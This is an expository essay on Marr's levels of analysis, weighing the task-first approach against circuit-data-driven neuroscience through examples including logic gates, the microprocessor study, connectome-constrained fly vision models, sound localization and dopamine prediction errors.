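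The neural counterpart of the feather, for Marr, was the receptive field of a retinal ganglion cell. The cell's wiring explains how it comes to have a centre and a surround with opposite effects, but not why it should have them. Marr's answer was mathematical, and Poggio outlined the reasoning. At an edge, brightness changes suddenly, so its second derivative crosses zero. A convenient way to take that derivative in an image is the Laplacian,

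∇² = ∂²/∂x² + ∂²/∂y²

which treats all directions alike and therefore gives a circular field. Because edges occur at many scales, the system should first blur the image to pick out one scale, but without losing track of where each edge is. These two aims conflict. If Δx is a filter's spread in position and Δω its spread in spatial frequency, then

Δx · Δω ≥ ½

This is the uncertainty principle. The filter that reaches the limit is G, the bell-shaped weighting that Marr's account of the retina combines with the Laplacian to give ∇²G.

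Anatomy alone would not have supplied that reason, but the reason may be wrong. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, counts zero-crossings among the dead ends of computer vision. A mistaken theory of the task can yield an elegant explanation for a receptive field that evolved for something else.

The bird analogy is good support for the claim that explanation needs a theory of the task, but much weaker support for the claim that research must begin with one. Marr ruled out studying *only* feathers, so researchers could still study feathers and airflow together. People could also see that birds fly long before they had a theory of flight, whereas researchers can't tell what area 17 is for just by watching it.

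For the order of research Marr had a different comparison, with physics. In the working paper he wrote that thermodynamics was, at least historically, the first stage in the study of matter, and that descriptions in terms of elementary components usually come later. Physicists did relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas,

PV = nRT

long before they could derive the relation from the motion of molecules. (Here n is the amount of gas and R is a constant.)

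But a gas has no task, so the gas law describes what a gas does when someone squeezes or heats it without raising the question of why that is the right thing to do. Physicists also found the law by measurement. Its closest counterpart in the study of vision is Reichardt and Poggio's equation for the steering of the fly, which describes behaviour. The history of physics therefore supports starting with behaviour, the level that Marr had replaced with computation. When he returned to the gas in *Vision*, he left out the point about which description came first.

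### One device, two functions

A stronger argument for premise 4 is that a complete physical description of a device may not determine what function it computes. The standard example is a logic gate, a component that turns two input voltages into one output voltage. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate in which every voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and trace the idea to the engineer Ralph Slutz in about 1950. The output is high only when both inputs are high. To treat the gate as a computer, one has to decide which voltage stands for 1 and which for 0:

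| Input A | Input B | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Consider the case of a logic gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high means 1, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, the same gate computes OR, because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Measuring the voltages more precisely would not settle which function the gate computes.

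Knowing how someone uses the gate does help. Suppose it controls an industrial press with two buttons. Each button gives a high voltage when pushed, and the press closes on a high output. The press closes only when the operator pushes both buttons, which keeps both hands out of the machine. The gate therefore computes AND. Now suppose the same gate is in a burglar alarm with sensors on two windows. Each sensor gives a high voltage while its window is closed, and the siren sounds on a low output. The siren sounds if either window is open, so the gate computes OR.

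Some devices are not ambiguous in this way. An inverter, which turns high into low and low into high, computes NOT under either labelling, and any circuit built only from unambiguous components is also unambiguous. But Fresco and colleagues argue that the ambiguity is common and extends to neurons, whose signals vary continuously. Someone who finds that a group of neurons computes a certain function therefore needs to show more before claiming that this function explains the animal's behaviour.

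The philosopher Frances Egan denies that anything is indeterminate here. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she argues that specifying the gate's behaviour at each voltage settles its computational description, and that labels such as AND and OR are only a gloss. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir points to a further problem, that one can group the physical states themselves in different ways. Take a device with low, medium and high voltages, whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in every other case. If high counts as 1 and low as 0, the device computes OR when medium counts as 1 and AND when medium counts as 0.

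Egan could reply that the full table of three voltages is still definite. Who is right matters little for Marr's purposes, because his computational level includes why the system computes what it does, and a table of voltages can't show whether the system is a safety device or a burglar alarm.

The example is limited, however, because the siren, the windows and the wires between them are physical things that a researcher could find by looking further along the circuit. Fresco and colleagues similarly suggest that, in the brain, the properties of neighbouring structures may show which function matters. So the gate is good evidence that studying a component in isolation does not reveal its function. Neuroscientists have since used a microprocessor to test the harder question of whether a complete record of a whole machine would reveal the functions of its components.

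### Four rules for a shop

If physical data leave the function open, one might hope that a theory of the task would fix it. Marr thought it did so for the cash register. He listed four conditions that shoppers would expect a bill to meet:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with an item costs the same as the item alone.
- The order of the goods does not affect the total.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately does not affect the total.
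- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Marr wrote that by a mathematical theorem these conditions define addition. They do not. Consider a shop that combines two prices x and y by the rule

x ⊕ y = ∛(x³ + y³)

and treats a refund as a negative price. This rule meets all four conditions:

- Nothing: x ⊕ 0 = ∛(x³) = x, and 0 ⊕ 0 = 0.
- Order: x³ + y³ = y³ + x³, so x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x.
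- Grouping: (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z and x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) both equal ∛(x³ + y³ + z³).
- Refunds: x ⊕ (−x) = ∛(x³ − x³) = 0.

Yet the shop would charge £2 for eight items at £1 each. For goods priced at £3, £4 and £5 it would charge £6, because 3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³. Fifth powers and fifth roots would also work, as would any other odd power and its matching root.

Marr identified the condition about piles with associativity, the grouping property in the list above, and the cube-root rule satisfies it. One might object that the rule fails the condition, because a customer who pays for the £3 and £4 items together and then for the £5 item hands over about £4.50 and then £5, which makes about £9.50 and not £6. But this objection adds the two payments in the ordinary way, and so assumes the operation that the conditions were meant to define.

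Switching to another currency doesn't exclude the cube-root rule either, because multiplying every price by the same factor multiplies the bill by that factor. It fails because n items at a penny each cost n pence, whereas under the rule a thousand of them would cost 10 pence. Together with the grouping condition, this fact about money implies that prices add. An item priced at m pence costs the same as m penny items, and one priced at n pence costs the same as n penny items, so the two together cost the same as m + n penny items, which is m + n pence.

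The mistake shows how easily a list of sensible constraints can fail to determine the computation. It does not show that one can do without the computational level, because the missing fact belongs there. Marr regarded a unique result as an important feature of a computational theory, yet he missed the gap in an example he had chosen for its simplicity. The cube-root rule is ordinary addition with each price relabelled as its cube, much as OR is AND with the labels swapped. In a shop, the first receipt would expose the error, but someone who proposes constraints for the visual system has to test them by experiment.

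### Problems without a simple theory

Marr also recognised that some problems might have no computational theory of the kind he wanted. In the 1977 article, he called a theory Type 1 if it splits neatly into an account of what the system computes and why, followed by algorithms for computing it. A Type 2 theory describes a problem that many processes solve simultaneously, when their interaction "is its own simplest description". Any shorter account would leave out some of the processes and therefore be wrong.

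Marr's example was protein folding. A protein starts as a long chain moving about in fluid. Many forces act on it, but only a few are decisive at any moment, and those few keep changing. A simplified theory has to ignore some of the forces, yet most of them are crucial at some stage. In 1977 the most promising work simulated the whole process in detail until the chain settled. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since made accurate predictions for a great many proteins, but it is a trained network with millions of parameters rather than the short theory that Marr suspected might not exist.

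Marr thought parts of vision might also lack a clean Type 1 theory. Julesz had proposed one for texture, in which people can tell two textures apart only if they differ in how often each brightness occurs, or in how often each pair of brightnesses occurs at a given separation. But Julesz himself found textures that differ in their pairs and still look the same. Marr's alternative was a collection of grouping processes with seemingly arbitrary preferences, such as one for vertical or horizontal arrangements. He admitted it was less attractive and advised readers not to be too distressed.

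Grammar was an even more awkward case for him. Early in the article, Marr presented Noam Chomsky's theory of English syntax as a model of what a computational theory should be. A few pages later he suggested that such a theory might be an illusion. He reasoned that speakers have to fit a many-sided thought into a single sequence of words, and that the rules of grammar might be no more than useful conventions for doing that. In *Vision* he went back to calling Chomsky's theory a true computational theory.

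Type 2 problems are a large exception to the priority claim, and the advice to start with a computational theory is wrong for them. Marr wrote that if syntax is a Type 2 problem, anything important we can learn about the brain from it will probably come from the details of how its processes are implemented, and that often the only way to explore those details is to build an implementation.

Nobody can be sure in advance which problems have a Type 1 theory, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists. In footnotes to the article, Marr adds that the two types are ends of a spectrum and that researchers would be wisest, for the time being, to work on problems that probably have Type 1 solutions. He expected to find these among the things people do fluently and without thinking, since it is hard to see how anyone could do them so reliably without a sound underlying method. Read this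 way, the claim that theory must come first is a strategy for choosing problems. Marr worried at least as much about researchers settling for a large, messy program as about their searching for a theory that doesn't exist, because such a program may bury the decision that would have led to a simple theory.

### Discovering the task

Reichardt and Poggio had a rival rule. In their 1976 paper on the fly, as Poggio recalled in 2012, they held that researchers must study a nervous system at all levels simultaneously. They also held that insights at higher levels help researchers ask the right questions and do the right experiments at lower ones, and Marr would have agreed with that. Poggio concluded that a theory without close contact with experiments is very likely to be sterile.

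Research on the fly illustrates this rule well. The fly's steering equation has separate terms for position and motion, which suggested that separate neural structures might handle the two. In the working paper, Marr reported early evidence that they do. Motion seemed to depend mainly on one set of light receptors in the fly's eye and position on another, and some mutant fruit flies responded normally to motion but not to position. A higher-level description therefore guided the physiological research, although that description had itself come from experiments on behaviour.

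A more serious objection to starting with the task is that researchers often have to discover the task from data. Marr partly conceded this in 1976, when he wrote that for human vision the hardest step is to formulate the problems, and that the available clues came from psychophysics, neurophysiology and clinical neurology. One of his main influences was a 1973 lecture by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington on patients with damage to the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain. Those with damage on the right side could recognise a bucket from an ordinary angle but had trouble recognising it from above.

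Even for stereo vision, Marr's best case, the computational theory he put first in his account depended on an earlier experiment. He described the computational problem as well defined "essentially because of" Julesz's demonstration that people see depth in random-dot stereograms. Without that result, a theorist could reasonably have thought the task was to recognise objects in each eye's image and then compare their positions.

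A defender of Marr can accommodate these cases by narrowing the claim. Julesz and Warrington studied what people can and can't see, which is evidence about the task, and neither started from neurons. The rule would then be to begin with evidence about performance and study the circuits later.

Pillow rejects even this version. In his view, the brain's problems are so hard that it often makes sense to look carefully at data before attempting a computational theory. He cites grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, as a basic discovery that no analysis of the task had anticipated. He also reverses premise 3, suggesting that many biological algorithms may be easier to understand from the hardware that embodies them. Both versions of the premise are claims about what has helped researchers, so choosing between them requires looking at the record of neuroscience.

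## What circuit data reveal when the task theory is left out

Someone who could record everything around a single component, such as a logic gate, might be able to work out its function. Such a complete record is possible for a microprocessor, though not for a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand at every level, to see whether those methods would recover what the engineers already knew.

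### A chip as the laboratory animal

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. A project called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. The resulting wiring diagram was good enough to simulate the chip and run the original games. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

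Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for play and had no controls, so nobody played the games and the chip only ran through the opening of each.

A satisfying explanation of the chip would resemble what electrical engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. An instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which are small storage locations inside the chip. The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

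### What each method found

An algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into types by their pattern of connections, as similar algorithms sort neurons. One type held values in step with the chip's clock, two worked mostly as inverters, and another controlled how the registers exchanged data with the rest of the chip. These groups are real, but the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the grouping doesn't explain how the chip executes an instruction.

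**Lesions.** Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors the lesion had no effect, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 lesions stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

Transistors do small jobs, such as helping to add two bits, that any program may need, so it would be misleading to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose that, of the games tested, only Pitfall uses a certain instruction before its first frame. Breaking a transistor that this instruction requires will stop Pitfall alone, though an untested game might need it just as much. The 1,565 harmless lesions could mislead in the same way, since the opening of a game uses only part of what the chip can do.

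Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted tuning curves, which show how often a transistor spiked against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. But none of the five they displayed has a direct role in setting brightness, and the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. Physiologists used the same kind of evidence when they called the cells of area 17 edge detectors.

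Most pairs among 64 of the chip's transistors showed little or no correlation, yet assuming that the transistors worked independently gave very poor predictions of how many would switch together. Brain recordings show the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong group patterns. Neuroscientists often hope to learn from this combination how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

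Averaging the transistor switching within a region of the chip imitates the local field potential, the combined electrical signal of the tissue around an electrode. Each region had its own rhythms, and signal strength varied with frequency roughly as it does in brains. The particular frequencies on the chip are a by-product of the computation, although some neuroscientists regard such rhythms as a clue to how brain regions communicate.

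**Granger causality.** This method tests whether the past of one signal, X, helps to predict another signal, Y. In its basic form it compares two equations:

Yₜ = Σ aₖ · Yₜ₋ₖ + error

Yₜ = Σ aₖ · Yₜ₋ₖ + Σ bₖ · Xₜ₋ₖ + error

If adding X to an equation improves its predictions of Y, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. For the chip, this method correctly showed the registers influencing the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during the game Pitfall, and it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. Someone who did not already know the chip could not have told which results were correct.

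Jonas and Kording applied dimensionality reduction to the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once. They arranged the activity in a matrix X and looked for two smaller matrices W and H, with no negative entries, that minimise ‖WH − X‖². This describes the activity as a mixture of six patterns. One pattern followed the chip's clock and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important to the chip's operation, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

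### How much the failure proves

The games are partly to blame for the poor results, because each one uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording concede that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been repeating a single piece of arithmetic. They add that neuroscientists face the same problem, since almost any behaviour engages many processes. The choice of behaviour also matters a great deal in models of nervous systems. *ApproxBrain* (2026) describes searches for the smallest set of neurons that lets a simulated walking circuit perform a task. Two tasks needed largely different neurons, and neither set contained the other. But choosing a behaviour that isolates one operation requires some idea of what the operations are, so anyone who defends the methods by blaming the games accepts part of Marr's argument.

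A chip differs from a brain in that it did not evolve, it does far less in parallel, and its transistors have far fewer inputs than a typical neuron. Averaging activity over a region may also be more informative in a brain, if neighbouring neurons do related work. But most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It is small and free of noise, its parts are all alike, and the experimenters could record or break any of them. If a method fails on the chip, we need a specific reason to expect it to work on a brain.

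Jonas and Kording stress that the wiring diagram was useful because it made the simulation possible. Anyone with the simulator can predict what the chip will do next, or after any lesion, without knowing what an adder is. Complete data were therefore enough for prediction. Marr complained that physiology described cells without explaining them, and the simulated chip is the extreme case of this, a perfect description without an explanation. Neuroscientists would need more than a wiring diagram even to predict what a brain will do, because the chip's transistors all follow one known rule, while neurons differ in how they respond to their inputs.

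The most serious doubt is whether the result shows a problem with the methods or with the order of research. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods were at fault. They tested what they called a naive use of common techniques, and they suggested that better ones might search explicitly for a hierarchy of functions or compare several processors. The study does not rule out that a purely data-driven method could find the adders.

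Jonas and Kording's study also doesn't show that a task theory would have helped, because nobody repeated the analyses with one. They believed it would: had they known the chip contained adders, they "could have searched for them". This is plausible, but the theory would have to be about the right task. In a sense, the lesion experiment already relied on a theory, that the chip's functions were the three games, and this theory made "Donkey Kong transistors" look like a discovery. The chip's actual task is to execute whatever instructions it receives. A detailed analysis of how to play Donkey Kong would not have helped anyone find the adders.

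### Strong signals and weak ones

Several of these methods assume that the signals accounting for most of the activity are the important ones. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this assumption can fail even in a small artificial network whose task the experimenters chose.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of ones and zeros. The easy question was linear, meaning that a weighted sum of the inputs determines the answer, as with "is the third digit a 1?". The hard question depended on combinations of digits, as with "is exactly one of these two digits a 1?". After training, the network answered both perfectly on strings it had never seen. The two answers play the same role in the last layer of units before the output, but the easy answer explained over 50 percent of the variance in that layer's activity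 and the hard answer explained about 5 percent.

A two-unit example shows how a weak signal can be just as usable as a strong one. Let e and h be the answers to the easy and hard questions, each either +1 or −1, and let the activities of the units be

u₁ = 3e + h and u₂ = 3e − h

If the two answers are independent, e explains 90 percent of the variance in each unit and h explains 10 percent. A physiologist would probably label both as easy-feature cells. But the next layer can recover either answer exactly, because u₁ + u₂ = 6e and u₁ − u₂ = 2h.

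The imbalance distorts the usual analyses. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activity varies most, and in the trained network the leading directions separated the easy answers cleanly but carried almost no information about the hard ones. Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by whether the same pairs of inputs produce similar responses in each. By this measure, a network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks.

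Part of the gap arises because networks learn simple features first, and features learned early take up more of the activity. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. The rest is largely because a network can compute a hard feature in several non-equivalent ways, so the feature's signal is spread over more dimensions and differs from one network to the next.

Silencing or stimulating a pattern of activity can show that it matters, but researchers usually choose which pattern to test using the same biased analyses. Ignoring variance would not solve this, because most of the dimensions in the toy network have no effect on its answers. Lampinen and colleagues recommend characterising the system's behaviour as completely as possible. In the toy network this would expose the problem, because the strong signal does not explain one of the two outputs. This is good evidence that researchers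 should know *what* a system computes before interpreting its activity, though knowing this does not require a theory of why the system computes it. It is not yet known whether brains have the same bias.

### Computing on disguised numbers

Lampinen and colleagues add an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, in which a computer works on encrypted data without ever decrypting it. A toy version of a scheme that Marten van Dijk, Craig Gentry and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this is possible. Choose a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, pick a whole number q and a small whole number r at random and compute

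c = 101q + 2r + m

The decrypted bit is 1 if dividing c by 101 leaves an odd remainder and 0 if it leaves an even one. The bit 1 becomes 712 when q = 7 and r = 2, and 411 when q = 4 and r = 3.

Adding the encrypted numbers gives 1,123, which leaves a remainder of 12 and therefore stands for 0. This is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 only when they differ. Multiplying them gives 292,632, which leaves a remainder of 35 and stands for 1, the AND of the two bits. With a constant 1, these two operations are enough to build any logic circuit. Practical schemes work on the same principle, but they use enormous numbers and have to stop the remainders from growing too large.

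Someone who recorded every number in a machine computing on homomorphically encrypted data, without knowing the secret key, would find no straightforward trace of the underlying bits. The machine would still be computing a definite function, which an observer could learn from its inputs and decrypted outputs. So a system can compute with information without representing it in a readable form. Brains are unlikely to use formats this hard to read. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficiency may push both brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

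### A wiring diagram with a task attached

If wiring alone says too little, adding a task might supply what is missing. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried this on the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections. The wiring comes from electron microscope images of small pieces of tissue, which they repeated across the eye like tiles. The voltage Vᵢ of each neuron follows the equation

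τ · dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Σⱼ α · σ · N · f(Vⱼ) + Vʳᵉˢᵗ + eᵢ

Here N is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and σ is +1 if they excite and −1 if they inhibit. N comes from the wiring data, and most of the signs come from data on gene activity. The function f passes on positive voltages and blocks negative ones, and eᵢ is the input from the light. The microscope can't measure the time constant τ, the resting voltage Vʳᵉˢᵗ or the strength α of a single synapse. Neurons of one type share these values, which leaves 734 unknown numbers. A network of the same size with no known wiring would have about 2.2 billion.

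Lappalainen and colleagues set the 734 numbers by training the model on clips from an animated film to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point of a scene. They used no recordings from real neurons. A second network translated the model neurons' activity into an estimate. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. They trained 50 models, which arrived at different values for the 734 numbers.

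They then compared the models' predictions with the results of 26 experimental studies. For all 32 cell types whose preference was known, the median prediction was right about whether the cell responds more to light or to dark. The models also identified T4 and T5 cells as the detectors of moving bright and dark edges. The models made a new prediction as well, that a cell type called TmY3 also detects motion.

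The models also bear on an old dispute about the algorithm. In Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector, two signals reinforce each other when something moves in the preferred direction. Barlow and William Levick proposed in 1965 that inhibition suppresses the response to movement in the opposite direction. Both mechanisms detect motion, so we can't choose between them from the task alone. The trained models showed suppression and no reinforcement. In the published *Peer Review File*, a referee pointed out that experimenters still disagree about what happens in the fly.

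The most informative results come from models that lacked one of the ingredients:

| What the model had | Light or dark preference | Whether a cell is direction-selective | Which direction it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and the task | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, no task | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Task, wiring without synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |
| Task, wiring without signs | Poor | Good | Poor |
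| Task, signs, and only which cell types connect | Good | Poor | Poor |

In the model with no task, the unknown parameters were random. The wiring still predicted whether neurons prefer light or dark, so circuit data can reveal some properties of neurons without any task. But this model could not predict direction selectivity, the property that makes these cells motion detectors. An ordinary image-processing network given the task but no fly wiring estimated optic flow more accurately than the fly models did, but it predicts nothing about the fly's neurons because its units don't correspond to them.

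Lappalainen and colleagues first wrote that connectivity measurements alone were enough to predict neural activity. A referee called this "not correct", and they changed the sentence, agreeing that knowledge of the computation "was also necessary". They knew which computation to choose because decades of experiments had shown that the circuit's cells detect motion. The study therefore supports using the task and the wiring together, as Reichardt and Poggio recommended, more than it supports starting with the task. It also needed no computational theory in Marr's full sense, since the training task specified what the circuit should compute and nobody had to state which facts about the world make the problem solvable.

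Lappalainen and colleagues also asked when this approach should work elsewhere. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, copied only the wiring and the sign of each connection, and retrained the copies on the same task. When the networks had 10 percent of the possible connections, the activity of matching neurons in the original and the copy had a median correlation of 0.85. At 80 percent, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding rough measurements of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case. The method should therefore work best in sparsely connected brains, or where synapse counts are a good guide to connection strength.

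### Later tests of the fly model

Even with both ingredients, the 50 models did not agree. For T4c, a cell type that prefers upward motion in the real fly, one group of models preferred upward motion (average task error 5.297), one preferred downward motion (5.316), and one had no preference (5.357). The correct group therefore did best, but only slightly. Lappalainen and colleagues suggested that task error might help to rank the models. In *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, Karaneen and colleagues (2026) retrained the models under nominally identical conditions. Performance stayed similar, but the group with the lowest error did not reliably match the real fly, and small changes in error could reorder the groups.

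In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) intervened on the 50 released models and found that conclusions about their circuits varied too. A search for a small set of cell types that would preserve the tuning of T4 and T5 succeeded in only 25 models. The models also failed to reproduce an illusion in which real flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of brightness ramps, as though it were moving. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 would show the effect, but only three did for each of the pattern's two versions, and none did for both. One possible reason is that training rewarded accurate estimates of motion, and the pattern doesn't move. If so, the assumed task differs from whatever shaped the fly's vision, although Dhawan's experiments don't establish this.

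A network's success at a task is also weak evidence that the task is what its wiring is for. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) joined a model of the fly's eye to the wiring of its whole brain and trained only the strengths of existing connections and the thresholds of neurons. Before any training, the network could tell blue circles from yellow ones with 92 percent accuracy. After training, it could tell circles from stars 64 percent of the time and judge which colour had more dots. But randomly rewired networks also did these tasks, and those allowed long connections reached 70 percent on shapes. The real wiring beat only the random networks that kept similar connection lengths. This suggests that the real wiring is economical, but the researchers had to supply the tasks.

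The brain's wiring data are also less certain than the chip's. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares nine versions of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading, from four flies and several ways of processing the images. Different reconstructions could differ about as much as different flies, and models trained on one version failed on another. Recordings of neural activity may resolve some of the ambiguity. Dhawan cites a 2025 result by Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar that wiring alone often doesn't determine a network's activity, but that adding recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can.

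### Reading function from structure

Wiring diagrams have sometimes led researchers to a function or a mechanism. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* recounts how images of a small piece of fly brain showed that different kinds of neuron connect to different positions along the branches of T4 and T5 cells. This suggested several mechanisms for detecting direction and prompted a decade of experiments. Zhao, Gruntman and colleagues (2025) note in *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* that a cell's preferred direction can be predicted from the lopsided shape of these branches. Physiologists already knew that the cells detected motion, and the wiring helped to explain how.

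Seung (2024) went further in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* and used the diagram to propose what a circuit is for. The connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system led Seung to predict that the cells belong to a circuit for seeing form, signal the local orientation of a pattern, and may help to complete broken contours. If recordings confirm these predictions, this is the best counterexample here to the rule that the task must come first. But orientation tuning and contour completion are ideas from earlier vision research, so Seung already knew some of the functions a visual circuit might have before interpreting the wiring.

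## Where starting from the task has worked in neuroscience, and where it has not

Whether to start from the task or from the circuit depends partly on which has worked. Two neuroscientists argued over this in *The Journal of Physiology* in May 2024. Máté Lengyel of the University of Cambridge wrote that Marr's three levels are a useful framework for neuroscience, and Pillow, at Princeton, disagreed. The articles followed a debate in Cambridge, and each author added a one-page reply, Lengyel's *Crosstalk rebuttal* (2024) and Pillow's *CrossTalk rebuttal* (2024).

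The two positions are less opposed than their titles suggest. According to the University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind*, Lengyel argues for a pluralistic approach that builds on Marr's insight and extends it to present-day computational neuroscience. Pillow revered the levels as a student and taught them for years. He now objects mainly to the field's enthusiasm for them, and doesn't want anyone to abandon them altogether. One of his complaints is that the claim that computational theory must come first has not in general led to progress on the difficult problems that brains solve.

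A pluralist defence of the levels does not answer this complaint, because a person can accept the levels and still reject the order. Shimon Edelman defends the order. He writes that a complete explanation needs every level, but that a clear hypothesis at the computational level matters most at the beginning of a project, because nothing else can guide the research. Pillow suspects that this advice appeals to people whose work is already computational, and admits that his own work is mostly driven by data.

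Pillow concedes that starting from the task has worked for "easy" problems, such as locating a sound, but says it has failed for "hard" ones, such as recognising an object. A success supports the claim that computational theory must come first only if someone analysed the task before anyone measured the circuit, and experimenters learned something new from the analysis.

### Locating a sound

A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. If the ears are a distance d apart and a distant source lies at an angle θ from straight ahead, the difference in arrival time is roughly

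Δt = d · sin θ / c

where c is the speed of sound. With ears 20 cm apart and a source 10 degrees to the left, Δt is about 0.1 milliseconds, roughly a tenth of the duration of a neuron's pulse. People can hear differences far smaller than that.

In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for neurons to measure the delay. Picture a row of neurons, with an axon from the left ear running along it from one end and an axon from the right ear running along it from the other. Each neuron fires only when pulses from both ears arrive together. Suppose there are five neurons and a pulse takes 100 microseconds to travel from one to the next. If the sound reaches the left ear Δt microseconds early, the pulses meet at neuron number

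k = 3 + Δt / 200

A sound from straight ahead activates neuron 3. A sound that reaches the left ear 200 microseconds before the right activates neuron 4, because the pulse from the left ear has had time to travel farther. The row converts the difference in arrival time into the position of the active neuron, which the rest of the brain can use.

Nobody had seen such a circuit in 1948. Forty years later, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found one in the brainstem of the barn owl, which hunts by sound. Axons from the two ears enter a cell layer called the nucleus laminaris from opposite sides. As Carr and Konishi moved an electrode deeper into the layer, signals from one ear arrived progressively later and signals from the other progressively earlier, as expected if the axons act as delay lines.

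Small mammals seem to locate sounds differently. In 2001 David McAlpine and colleagues reported that many neurons in the guinea pig respond most strongly to delays longer than the animal's head can produce. Such a cell can't mark a single position, but its firing rate changes most steeply for sounds near the midline, so the brain could locate the source by comparing overall activity on its two sides. In 2002 Antje Brand and colleagues blocked inhibition in gerbils with a drug and saw the cells' preferred delays move towards zero, which suggests that precisely timed inhibition helps set the delays that Jeffress attributed to axons. Researchers still argue about the details.

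The geometry is the same for owls and gerbils, so the theory of the task still held after researchers discovered that not all animals use the same algorithm. In 2004, Nicol Harper and McAlpine used the task to explain the difference. They calculated that the best code depends on the size of the head and the pitch of the sound, and that an animal with a small head does better at low pitches with two broad groups of cells than with a row of finely tuned ones. But they did this calculation after the recordings had shown the difference.

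### Dopamine and the prediction of reward

Temporal-difference learning is a method for estimating how much reward lies ahead. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the 1980s, drawing on both computer science and the psychology of animal learning. The learner keeps an estimate V of the future reward to expect in each situation, and at each step it computes a prediction error

δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

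Here r is the reward just received, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(now). Each step corrects the estimate made just before it, so the learner doesn't have to wait for the final outcome.

Consider an animal that sees a light at unpredictable moments and then gets juice worth 1, with γ = 1. At first the light means nothing, so V(light) = 0. The light produces no error and the juice produces an error of 1. After training V(light) = 1, and the errors are different:

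- When the light appears, δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.
- When the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.
- If the experimenter withholds the juice, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 at the moment it was due.

In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded this pattern from dopamine neurons in the midbrain of monkeys. The cells fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired in response to the cue but not the juice, and they stopped firing when expected juice did not come. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski matched the cells' activity to the equation in 1996, and Schultz, Dayan and Montague presented the case together in 1997.

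The order of events fits poorly with the claim that computational theory must come first. The algorithm was older than the recordings, but nobody had used it to predict what dopamine neurons would do. Once the recordings were made, the theory immediately explained puzzling responses in them. Its own predictions came afterwards. If an animal already expects juice because of one cue, it should learn nothing about a second cue presented with the first, since there is no prediction error to learn from. Schultz's group confirmed in 2001 that dopamine neurons hardly respond to such a redundant cue. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons at the moment of the expected reward, and the rats did learn about the redundant cue.

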